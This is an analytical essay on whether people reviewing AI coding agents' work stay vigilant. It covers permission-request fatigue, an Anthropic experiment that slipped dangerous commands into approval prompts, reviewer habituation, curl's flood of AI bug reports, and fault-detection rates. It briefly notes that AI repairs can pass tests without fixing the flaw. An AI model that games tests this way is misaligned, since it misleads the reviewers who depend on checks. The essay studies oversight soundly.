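The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, because British radar operators were missing submarines late in their shifts. In an experiment he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. The pointer made a double jump about 24 times an hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about one in six of these jumps during the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after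 that.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which people corrected when they got the chance. In further experiments with harder pictures, people still missed some rare objects.

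Better coding agents should make faults rarer. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the faults but let fewer through overall, so a falling detection rate doesn't by itself mean that the accepted work is getting worse. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss 35 tools if there were 500 to find, but only 3 if there were 10.

Becoming more lenient can even be sensible. Let p be the chance that a change is faulty, c_M the cost of missing a fault, and c_F the cost of a needless objection. Suppose that a reviewer notices something odd, which is R times as likely to appear in a faulty change as in a sound one. To keep the expected cost down, the reviewer should object only if

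$$R > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

If half of all changes are faulty, and missing a fault is as harmful as objecting needlessly, any R above 1 is enough to justify an objection. If only 1% are faulty, R must exceed 99, so the reviewer should let most oddities go. But if missing a fault is 99 times as harmful as a needless objection, the threshold is 1 again, even at that low fault rate. A reviewer can therefore reasonably relax after a hundred good changes when checking a colour change on a web page, but not when checking the code that handles payments.

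Automation bias, a different failing, is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that usually pointed out problems. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases even though the gauges showed otherwise. The closest parallel in code review is a person who checks less carefully because an AI reviewer has raised no objections.

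People are worse at catching an automatic system's failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers monitored a system that detected engine faults while doing two other tasks. They caught only about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, they did well in either case. Code reviewers usually have their own code to write, and the tools they depend on are reliable most of the time.

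A longer-term worry, which goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, is that people who mostly supervise a machine lose practice at the task and so become less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that coding agents already do this to the people who oversee them. This is plausible, but much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of automation, such as essay writing, and reviewers also gain a kind of practice from reading so much code.

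Code review differs from all these tasks in ways that should help reviewers, who set their own pace, can run the program, and know that colleagues may hold them responsible. But their job is harder than spotting a jumping pointer, because a fault in code may look normal. The same tendencies probably appear in code review, but there's no reason to expect the same percentages.

### Clicking through an agent's requests

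Approving a coding agent's actions is more repetitive than reviewing pull requests. The agent often pauses for permission to run a command or edit a file, sometimes hundreds of times a day. The danger is habituation, in which people respond less to a request the more often they see it.

Computer security researchers had already studied this with warning messages. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and kept falling with further repetition. Anthony Vance and several of the same researchers later ran a three-week experiment on people's phones. Users heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

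Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides direct evidence about coding agents, reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests. We can conclude very little from that rate alone. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so users who refuse 3% may be rejecting many harmless ones.

Anthropic's experiment is much stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work with Claude Code in a practice environment. At some point, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had answered 50 or more requests.

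The low overall rate is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic ran the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer whose own files were at risk might look more carefully. The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The announcement doesn't say whether the research firm chose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

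The same users can be much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code shows them. Plans may need correcting more often than commands, and people can reject a plan as a matter of taste. Even so, the contrast suggests that people save their attention for decisions that seem worth it. A pull request is more like a plan than a single command, so the 13.6% shouldn't be read as code reviewers' detection rate.

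Many users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example by asking to run a script without showing what it would do. A few reports fall into both groups. Since people are more likely to report trouble than uneventful use, these counts can't show how risky either practice is.

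Some quick approvals seem to come from fatigue rather than trust. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when they were short of time. Others seem to have found a different way to supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the work and stepping in when it looks wrong may be better supervision than approving hundreds of requests one by one.

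That only helps if people can tell when something looks wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people doing Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a defect that made a check fail, or had a defect that passed every check. Participants readily spotted the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or found evidence of it and misread it.

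In the 12 interviews before the experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they often realised how little they had checked only after something broke. This makes self-reports like those in Newman and colleagues' survey harder to interpret, because some reviewers may not know that they weren't thorough enough. Better displays don't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

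### Do code reviewers become more lenient with practice?

For pull requests, the most direct evidence of habituation comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects during the first seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

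Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the results best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. A general softening of standards doesn't seem to explain the results, since approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same months. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, either.

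The number of comments reviewers write depends on how much there is to object to, as well as on how closely they inspect the code. If the agents' code improved during 2025, careful reviewers would approve more of it and write fewer comments, which is the pattern in the data. All four main agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They also found that the reviewers who became more approving cut their comments the most, but some of that link is automatic because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes.

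The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have read more slowly and carefully, but it is more likely that the requests sat longer in a queue. Yu and colleagues favor the queue explanation, and the waiting times at He and colleagues' company make it believable. Neither set of records shows when a person started to read, so neither can confirm it.

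Another study of public projects seems to find the reverse. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. The fall may reflect growing caution, but for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had set the agent going, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an author checking their own work, and more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

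The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the fall in unreviewed merges begins. One study also tracks how individual reviewers behave, while the other counts merges that nobody reviewed. A project can start requiring human review of every agent-written change while its reviewers begin to look less closely.

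## What happens in open-source projects, where anyone can submit AI-written code?

Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes. The maintainers, who decide what to accept, are often volunteers. A stranger who submits AI-written code leaves almost all the work of checking it to them. A company, by contrast, pays both its authors and its reviewers, so it bears the whole cost when one wastes the other's time.

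### What one submission costs

Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. His post *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that each report of a possible security flaw took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours.

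Someone might spend ten minutes asking a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and forwarding the answer. If three people then spend half an hour each finding out that the flaw doesn't exist, the team loses 90 minutes, nine times what the sender spent. In a bad case, four people spend three hours each, and the team loses 12 hours, 72 times what the sender spent. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he pointed out that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. One difficult report could take up a volunteer's time for the whole week.

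At the time, curl also paid for confirmed flaws. By Stenberg's count, it paid over $100,000 for 87 of them, or about $1,150 each. Senders lost nothing by being wrong, so one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right could expect about $11 for ten minutes' work.

The ten minutes are an assumption, and Stenberg's times are rough guesses by someone frustrated with bad reports. But the imbalance doesn't depend much on either. Even a sender who took a full hour would spend less time than the team did in the mildest case.

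### Who reviews the agents' pull requests?

Security reports are hard to ignore because one of them might be real. Maintainers can more easily leave pull requests unread, and they seem to leave most of those written by agents unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, drawn from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000. All were in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). About 61% had no recorded review, AI reviewers alone handled another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

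The picture changes when agents' work is set beside human work in the same projects. Duma and colleagues found 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests in projects that had both:

| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

In projects where the sample included both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure for agent-written pull requests therefore mostly reflects which projects the agents were working in. The other 23,980 agent-written pull requests were in projects with no human-written ones in the sample, and only about 10% of them had a human reviewer. Many of those projects may belong to one person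 who runs agents and has nobody else to ask for a review, but the study didn't test this.

Within the same projects, human-only review was about three times as common for human-written pull requests as for agents'. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with a program that looks for patterns in the text. Instructions to an agent made up 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Another few percent were commands to automatic tools. The program labelled everything else "human review", which came to 66% of the human comments on agents' pull requests and 94% on people's.

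The labels exaggerate the extent to which people supervise agents instead of reviewing their code. Suppose a reviewer notices that a change crashes on an empty list. If she asks a human author to fix it, the labelling program counts her comment as review. If she tells Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to fix it, the program probably counts her comment as an instruction. Going by the study's totals, pull requests with a human reviewer drew an average of 1.4 "human review" comments when an agent wrote them and 2.4 when a person did. Including instructions to agents raises the first average to 2.0, so the labelling could explain up to about half of the gap.

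The "human review" label is also very broad, covering both detailed objections to the design and comments like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds but gave up because the people sorting them disagreed too often. They checked 800 comments by hand and found that the program had labelled 96.5% correctly, but that figure only measures how well it separates instructions from other remarks. It doesn't show how many of those other remarks were substantive.

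The study also counts every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, but someone may well have read many of the 61% and approved them without commenting. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes either. The researchers removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that turned out to come from bots or AI tools, but some people don't mention that they used AI, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

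AIDev dates from 2025, and practice may have changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues, who counted only merged pull requests, found that merging agents' work without review had become much rarer by early 2026.

### How maintainers decide what to read

Comments can't show why a maintainer opened one pull request and left another. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. Most said they now had more to review. About 61% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though only 26% called it a major one.

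Few respondents rejected AI-written work outright. Before reviewing it, 67% wanted the automatic tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was, and 13% left AI-written work until last. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a pull request was a vague, generic description that read as if AI had written it (65%), followed by missing tests and very large changes that nobody had split up (51% each).

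These checks help maintainers who are short of time, because they can spot a missing test in a minute but might need an hour to read the code. But an agent can also write tests and a polished description. A requirement filters out careless contributors only if it takes them more effort to meet than it takes careful ones, and tests and descriptions are getting easier for everyone to produce. That may be why many respondents also wanted to know who would answer questions about the code and maintain it later.

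Passing the tests didn't make AI-written work as acceptable as human work. Respondents said how likely they were to accept a change that passed without asking for more explanation. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tidying | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
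| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Trust dropped most for reorganised code, where a reviewer depends most on the author's word. Tests may not reveal that the program now behaves differently in some unusual case, so the reviewer has to trust that the author understood the old code. Trust in security-sensitive code was already low, because hardly anyone would accept it without an explanation, whoever wrote it.

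The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues accept that this makes the gaps upper bounds. They collected 3,873 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn but received only 261 responses, so people with strong feelings about AI submissions may also be overrepresented.

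People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. If maintainers postponed or skipped agents' work as readily as these answers suggest, Duma and colleagues should have found less human participation in it, but they found about the same amount. However, their data don't separate strangers' pull requests from those of a project's own members, who can use agents without losing their colleagues' trust. Several respondents made that distinction, saying that little changed when someone they knew took responsibility for the AI's work.

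### Curl's bug bounty

Curl started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019 through a website called HackerOne. For several years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. The team then had to check at least 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven. At 90 minutes a report, that takes 30 hours instead of ten.

Stenberg blamed much of this on AI slop, or careless AI-generated material. In July 2025 he estimated that slop made up about a fifth of all submissions, so most of the invalid reports were not obviously AI-generated, although he suspected that many were. In his weekly letter *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), he counted twelve HackerOne reports in seven days, none of which was a confirmed vulnerability.

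He tried several remedies, which he described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Users he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived in the following weeks. Curl went back to HackerOne in March because GitHub's reporting tools lacked features the team needed, but it did not resume payments.

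Then the reports came back in greater numbers, and most of them were good. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), slop was no longer a problem and the team was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025. Of these, 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, three times the earlier share, so the team had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

Real reports take more work than false ones because, after checking them, somebody must write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw, and publish an explanation for users. In May, with more than one report arriving each day, Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife was worried about his hours. The reports also crowded out ordinary code review. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) he mentions apologising to other curl developers because he hadn't got round to their pull requests.

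Ending the payments probably discouraged some people who submitted slop only for the money, but better AI tools seem the likelier reason for the rise in quality. The tools improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same flood of better reports. Still, curl changed too many things at once for anyone to be sure. Payment alone also can't explain why curl suffered so much, because HackerOne's figures for the year before the closure showed no meaningful increase at other projects that paid, such as Ruby and Node.

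In July 2026 the team refused all security reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers had time to review waiting pull requests and work on neglected parts of the code. However, they also went on holiday, and the number of open pull requests rose during the month before returning to normal, so the month is not a clear test of what a project can do when its reviewers get their time back.

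The pause could have delayed the report of a serious flaw, but luckily it didn't. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanner to find and report curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and, as Stenberg explained, released the next version early, with fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities as well. If the researcher had found the flaw at the start of July, the report would have had to wait a month.

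AI tools had been useful to curl before that, and Stenberg credits three of them with prompting 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. But correct reports can still take more time than they are worth. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg and his colleagues judged that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 weren't bugs at all, and 1 had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove.

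By that count, 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, a far better result than in 2025. Only 11% counted as vulnerabilities, although curl had by then become stricter about what it would call one. Most described problems that no user had run into, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so minor. The maintainers, who already needed help telling true reports from false ones, now also have to decide which true ones can wait.

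Curl's latest response, in place since 26 October, is to ask reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that anyone can help judge and fix them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He considers that acceptable because the most serious flaws stay private.

### Rules for outsiders

Other projects have had more trouble with pull requests than curl has, and some have written rules about AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. Outright bans are less common. The Linux distribution Gentoo adopted one in 2024, citing copyright, ethics and quality.

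Bans and disclosure rules depend on the sender's honesty, and curl's form shows how quickly that can fail. They also give people a reason to lie, because a newcomer who admits using AI can expect extra questions that they might avoid by keeping quiet. Still, a disclosure rule can help among people who intend to follow it. Rahman and colleagues describe another study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller review discussions. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that write one may already have had more attentive reviewers.

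Other rules make submitting code more work, whether or not the sender admits to using AI. A project can limit how many pull requests one person may have open, or require newcomers to discuss a problem before sending code for it. When Rahman and colleagues asked for suggestions, 171 people gave usable ones. Of these, 18% wanted controls like these, and 33% wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change if it goes wrong. Such requirements move some of the checking back to the sender, who does it once, before several maintainers get involved.

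Projects also depend on the websites that host them. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after bad reports, but a new account starts afresh. Stenberg would like to be able to limit how many reports a person can send and set a minimum account age. He rejected charging a fee for each report, refundable if the report proved genuine, because international payments and disputes would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

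All these barriers affect newcomers most. A limit on new accounts stops careless senders, but it also stops a student with a good first fix. Most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted something gentler than automatic closure. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code without much thought, 81% would handle it differently, for example by asking the newcomer for more before reviewing it.

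Even so, newcomers may be getting less help. Of the 195 usable answers about how respondents' communication had changed, 28% described a move from teaching towards blunter, more businesslike exchanges. One reviewer no longer writes long educational comments on what looks like unedited AI output, and helps newcomers only once they show they understand their change. That is a reasonable way to save time, but beginners who don't yet understand the code need explanations most.

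Rahman and colleagues summarise a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues. People who contributed only once got their pull requests merged 18% less often than the researchers estimated they would have without the rise of AI contributions. This is the best available estimate of the harm to outsiders, but some of the drop may be deserved, because one-time contributors now include people who send careless AI output, and the summary doesn't separate them from honest beginners.

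Projects could turn away many casual contributors without losing much code. An older study by Pinto and colleagues found that they made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but accounted for under 2% of commits. The larger loss would be future reviewers, because open-source projects rarely hire them and have to find most of them among people who started with a small contribution. A project that discourages newcomers to save its maintainers' time may therefore have fewer maintainers in a few years.

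## How many defects do reviewers miss in AI-written code?

A team that merges more code will usually merge more faults with it, even if its reviewers read as carefully as before. The number of escaped defects is

$$E = N \times f \times (1 - d)$$

where N is the number of changes, f is the average number of faults in a change when it reaches review, and d is the detection rate. Suppose that 100 changes contain 0.2 faults each and reviewers find half of them. There are 20 faults, and 10 escape. If AI triples the number of changes and the busier reviewers find only 35% of the faults, 39 out of 60 escape.

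| Changes | Faults per change | Detection rate | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 50% | 10 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 50% | 30 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 35% | 39 |
| 300 | 0.154 | 35% | 30 |
| 300 | 0.051 | 35% | 10 |

The extra volume raises the number of escaped defects from 10 to 30, and weaker review adds another 9. To return to 10, the fault rate would have to fall to about 0.051 per change, a quarter of what it was. A rate of 0.154 would only restore the old ratio of one escaped defect for every ten changes. That might be good enough if the additional changes build separate products, each with its own users. If all 300 changes go into the same payment system, its customers would still face three times as many faults as before.

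Detection can also fall across an organisation without any single reviewer getting worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%, the share with a silent approval fell from 50% to 47%, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Suppose that a substantive review finds 60% of the defects in a pull request and a silent approval finds 20% (both figures are invented), while people find none in pull requests they don't review. The overall human detection rate would then have fallen from 33% (0.39 × 60% + 0.50 × 20%) to 22% (0.21 × 60% + 0.47 × 20%). The number of pull requests also grew by a factor of 3.1. If each contained 0.2 defects on average, human reviewers would have missed about 13 defects in every 100 pull requests before the change and about 48 in the corresponding 310 afterwards, although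 tests and AI reviewers would catch some of them.

Companies can count N from their logs, but f and d are hard to estimate separately. Reviewers' comments about defects reflect the ones they found (f × d), while later reverts and bug reports reflect the ones they missed (f × (1 − d)). So the falling comment counts in Yu and colleagues' study could mean better code or less careful reviewing.

### Does AI-written code have more faults?

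The fairest way to compare fault rates is to give people and AI the same task. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) did this in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written in Python, Java or C. They then had OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder write each function again from its description.

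The researchers checked both versions with static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The AI versions had about half as many lines and branches as the human versions. In Python and Java, the AI versions triggered more security warnings, and more serious ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human versions had more high-severity memory warnings.

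For ordinary defects, too, whether AI code does worse than human code depends on the programming language. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), the analysers flagged about 4,000 fewer AI functions than human ones in Python but about 22,000 more in Java. If that dataset had as many functions as its successor (285,000 in Python and 222,000 in Java), the differences are about 1 and 10 percentage points.

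A warning doesn't always indicate a bug. Cotroneo and colleagues left out rules about formatting and documentation but still applied 350 rules to Python and 226 to Java. One rule flags variables that are used before they have a value, which will usually cause a crash. Others flag unused values or functions with too many branches, and such code may work perfectly. An analyser also can't check whether code does what it was meant to do, so a checkout that subtracts a discount twice could pass every rule. The short AI functions may even get fewer warnings by leaving out necessary checks, because they then have fewer lines to flag.

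The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on the analyser. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compares fixes that developers and the AI model Llama 3.3 wrote for real problems in open-source projects. One analyser, Bandit, reported 1,383 new vulnerabilities in the model's code and 1,055 in the developers'. CodeQL, which is more conservative, reported 62 and 41. Both tools found more vulnerabilities in the model's code, by 31% and 51%, but Bandit's counts were more than 20 times CodeQL's. At least some of the vulnerabilities were real. In one fix for the software project Qiskit, the model's code would have run any text a user supplied as code, without the safeguards in the developers' version.

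The fault rate that matters for review is the rate in submitted changes. The models in the function comparison worked from a description alone, but a coding agent can run its code and repair failures before anyone else looks at it. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that published error rates leave out faults that someone fixes before saving the change. That omission is useful for studying review, because those faults never reach a reviewer. But *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) notes that a repair can pass a program's tests without removing the security flaw it was meant to fix. A pull request that touches ten files can also have faults in how the pieces fit together, which don't show up when researchers examine one function at a time.

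Most of these results also come from older models. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers flagged defects in its code on about two thirds of the tasks and security problems on about one third. But the researchers drew the tasks from a collection they had built from the functions most prone to problems, so these rates aren't typical.

Other well-known results don't include a comparison with human-written code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal found vulnerabilities, most of critical or high severity, in the output of all seven popular models they tested. The often-quoted figure that about 40% of Copilot's code is vulnerable comes from 89 tasks that Pearce and colleagues built in 2021 around known types of security flaw. These results show that AI-written code needs a security review, but not whether it needs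 one more than human-written code does.

People who write code with AI don't always catch its mistakes before submitting it. *Helpful or Harmful?* by Perry and colleagues describes an experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Participants with access to an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than those without it on four of the five tasks, but rated their work as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences between people with and without AI help in a study of 58 people doing a single task in C.

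Records from real projects are more favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that programmers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with about 42% of human commits in the same projects, but that may only mean that people give agents a lot of bugs to fix. Many faults never lead to a revert, as at He and colleagues' company. Even if agents' changes did contain 32% fewer faults each, the total number of faults would still rise if the number of changes grew more than about 1.5-fold.

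The example team would need AI-written code to have a quarter as many faults as human code, and none of these comparisons suggests that it does. They also don't show that AI-written code is generally worse, and few of them test the kind of coding agents that now submit pull requests.

### What share of the faults do people find?

Researchers can measure a detection rate directly only in code whose faults they already know. The clearest results come from security experiments that predate coding agents. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably better at finding them.

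In 2021 Braz and colleagues asked 146 people to review code that failed to check what users typed into it, a common and well-understood flaw. Even after the researchers warned that the code contained a vulnerability, 60 of them (41%) couldn't find it. In a 2022 experiment with 150 people, they reported that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect the flaw. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

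These were artificial reviews of unfamiliar, human-written code, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a company's own team. The more useful finding is that reviewers who are thinking about design can overlook a flaw they would have found if asked to look for it. Many of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their attention had shifted towards design, so they may be catching a smaller share of security flaws even if they read as closely as before.

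Recent experiments are larger but provide less evidence about detection. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected 1,788 reviews from 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three came from earlier experiments and contained eight planted bugs in total. The fourth was written by an AI and contained none. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. They counted the comments but not the bugs those comments identified.

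In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it, which was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as human or AI made no clear difference. This is good evidence that reviewers catch fewer mistakes in complex code, but the participants had to judge one specific suggestion, while reviewers of a pull request must first work out where the problem might be.

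In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people often missed silent defects. The experiment comes closer to ordinary work with agents, but participants supervised an agent on their own task instead of reviewing a colleague's pull request. It also had no matching set of human-written faults.

Project records can at least show whether reviewers are commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. On pull requests without such signs, comments fell even though the share that got a human review stayed near 80%.

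The paper suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, but the code could also have been better, or AI reviewers may have dealt with the obvious problems first. Comments became much rarer on both AI and human pull requests, so the drop doesn't look like a reaction to AI-written code in particular. However, some of the pull requests counted as human may have involved AI that left no trace.

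A team can estimate its detection rate without planting any faults if two people review the same changes independently. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer's detection rate is about 50% and that their 10 faults are about half of a total of 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 probably remain. The method tends to overestimate detection rates, because both reviewers are likely to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

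### Do people read more carefully when they think AI wrote the code?

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether an AI label alone changes how people read code. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code was based on versions of open-source projects from before October 2021, which people wrote without today's AI tools. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They showed each of these passages with the label to some participants and without it to others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

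An eye tracker recorded how long people's eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading. People looked at the labelled passages for longer, especially the complicated ones. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) to a 6-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds (60%) to a 25-line passage. The length of the jumps didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

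The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Reading a passage twice in the same way is a more thorough check, but it doesn't shorten the jumps. The label also highlighted the code and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt rather than reading the code more suspiciously.

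The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped people find faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, but they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed and didn't count the faults people found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. However, this may be because people naturally keep looking at a bug once they've noticed it.

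The interviews suggest that the label can change what reviewers pay attention to. Twenty participants said they had judged all the code the same way, but 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI more could therefore spend extra time on an AI-written function and still miss an error in its logic.

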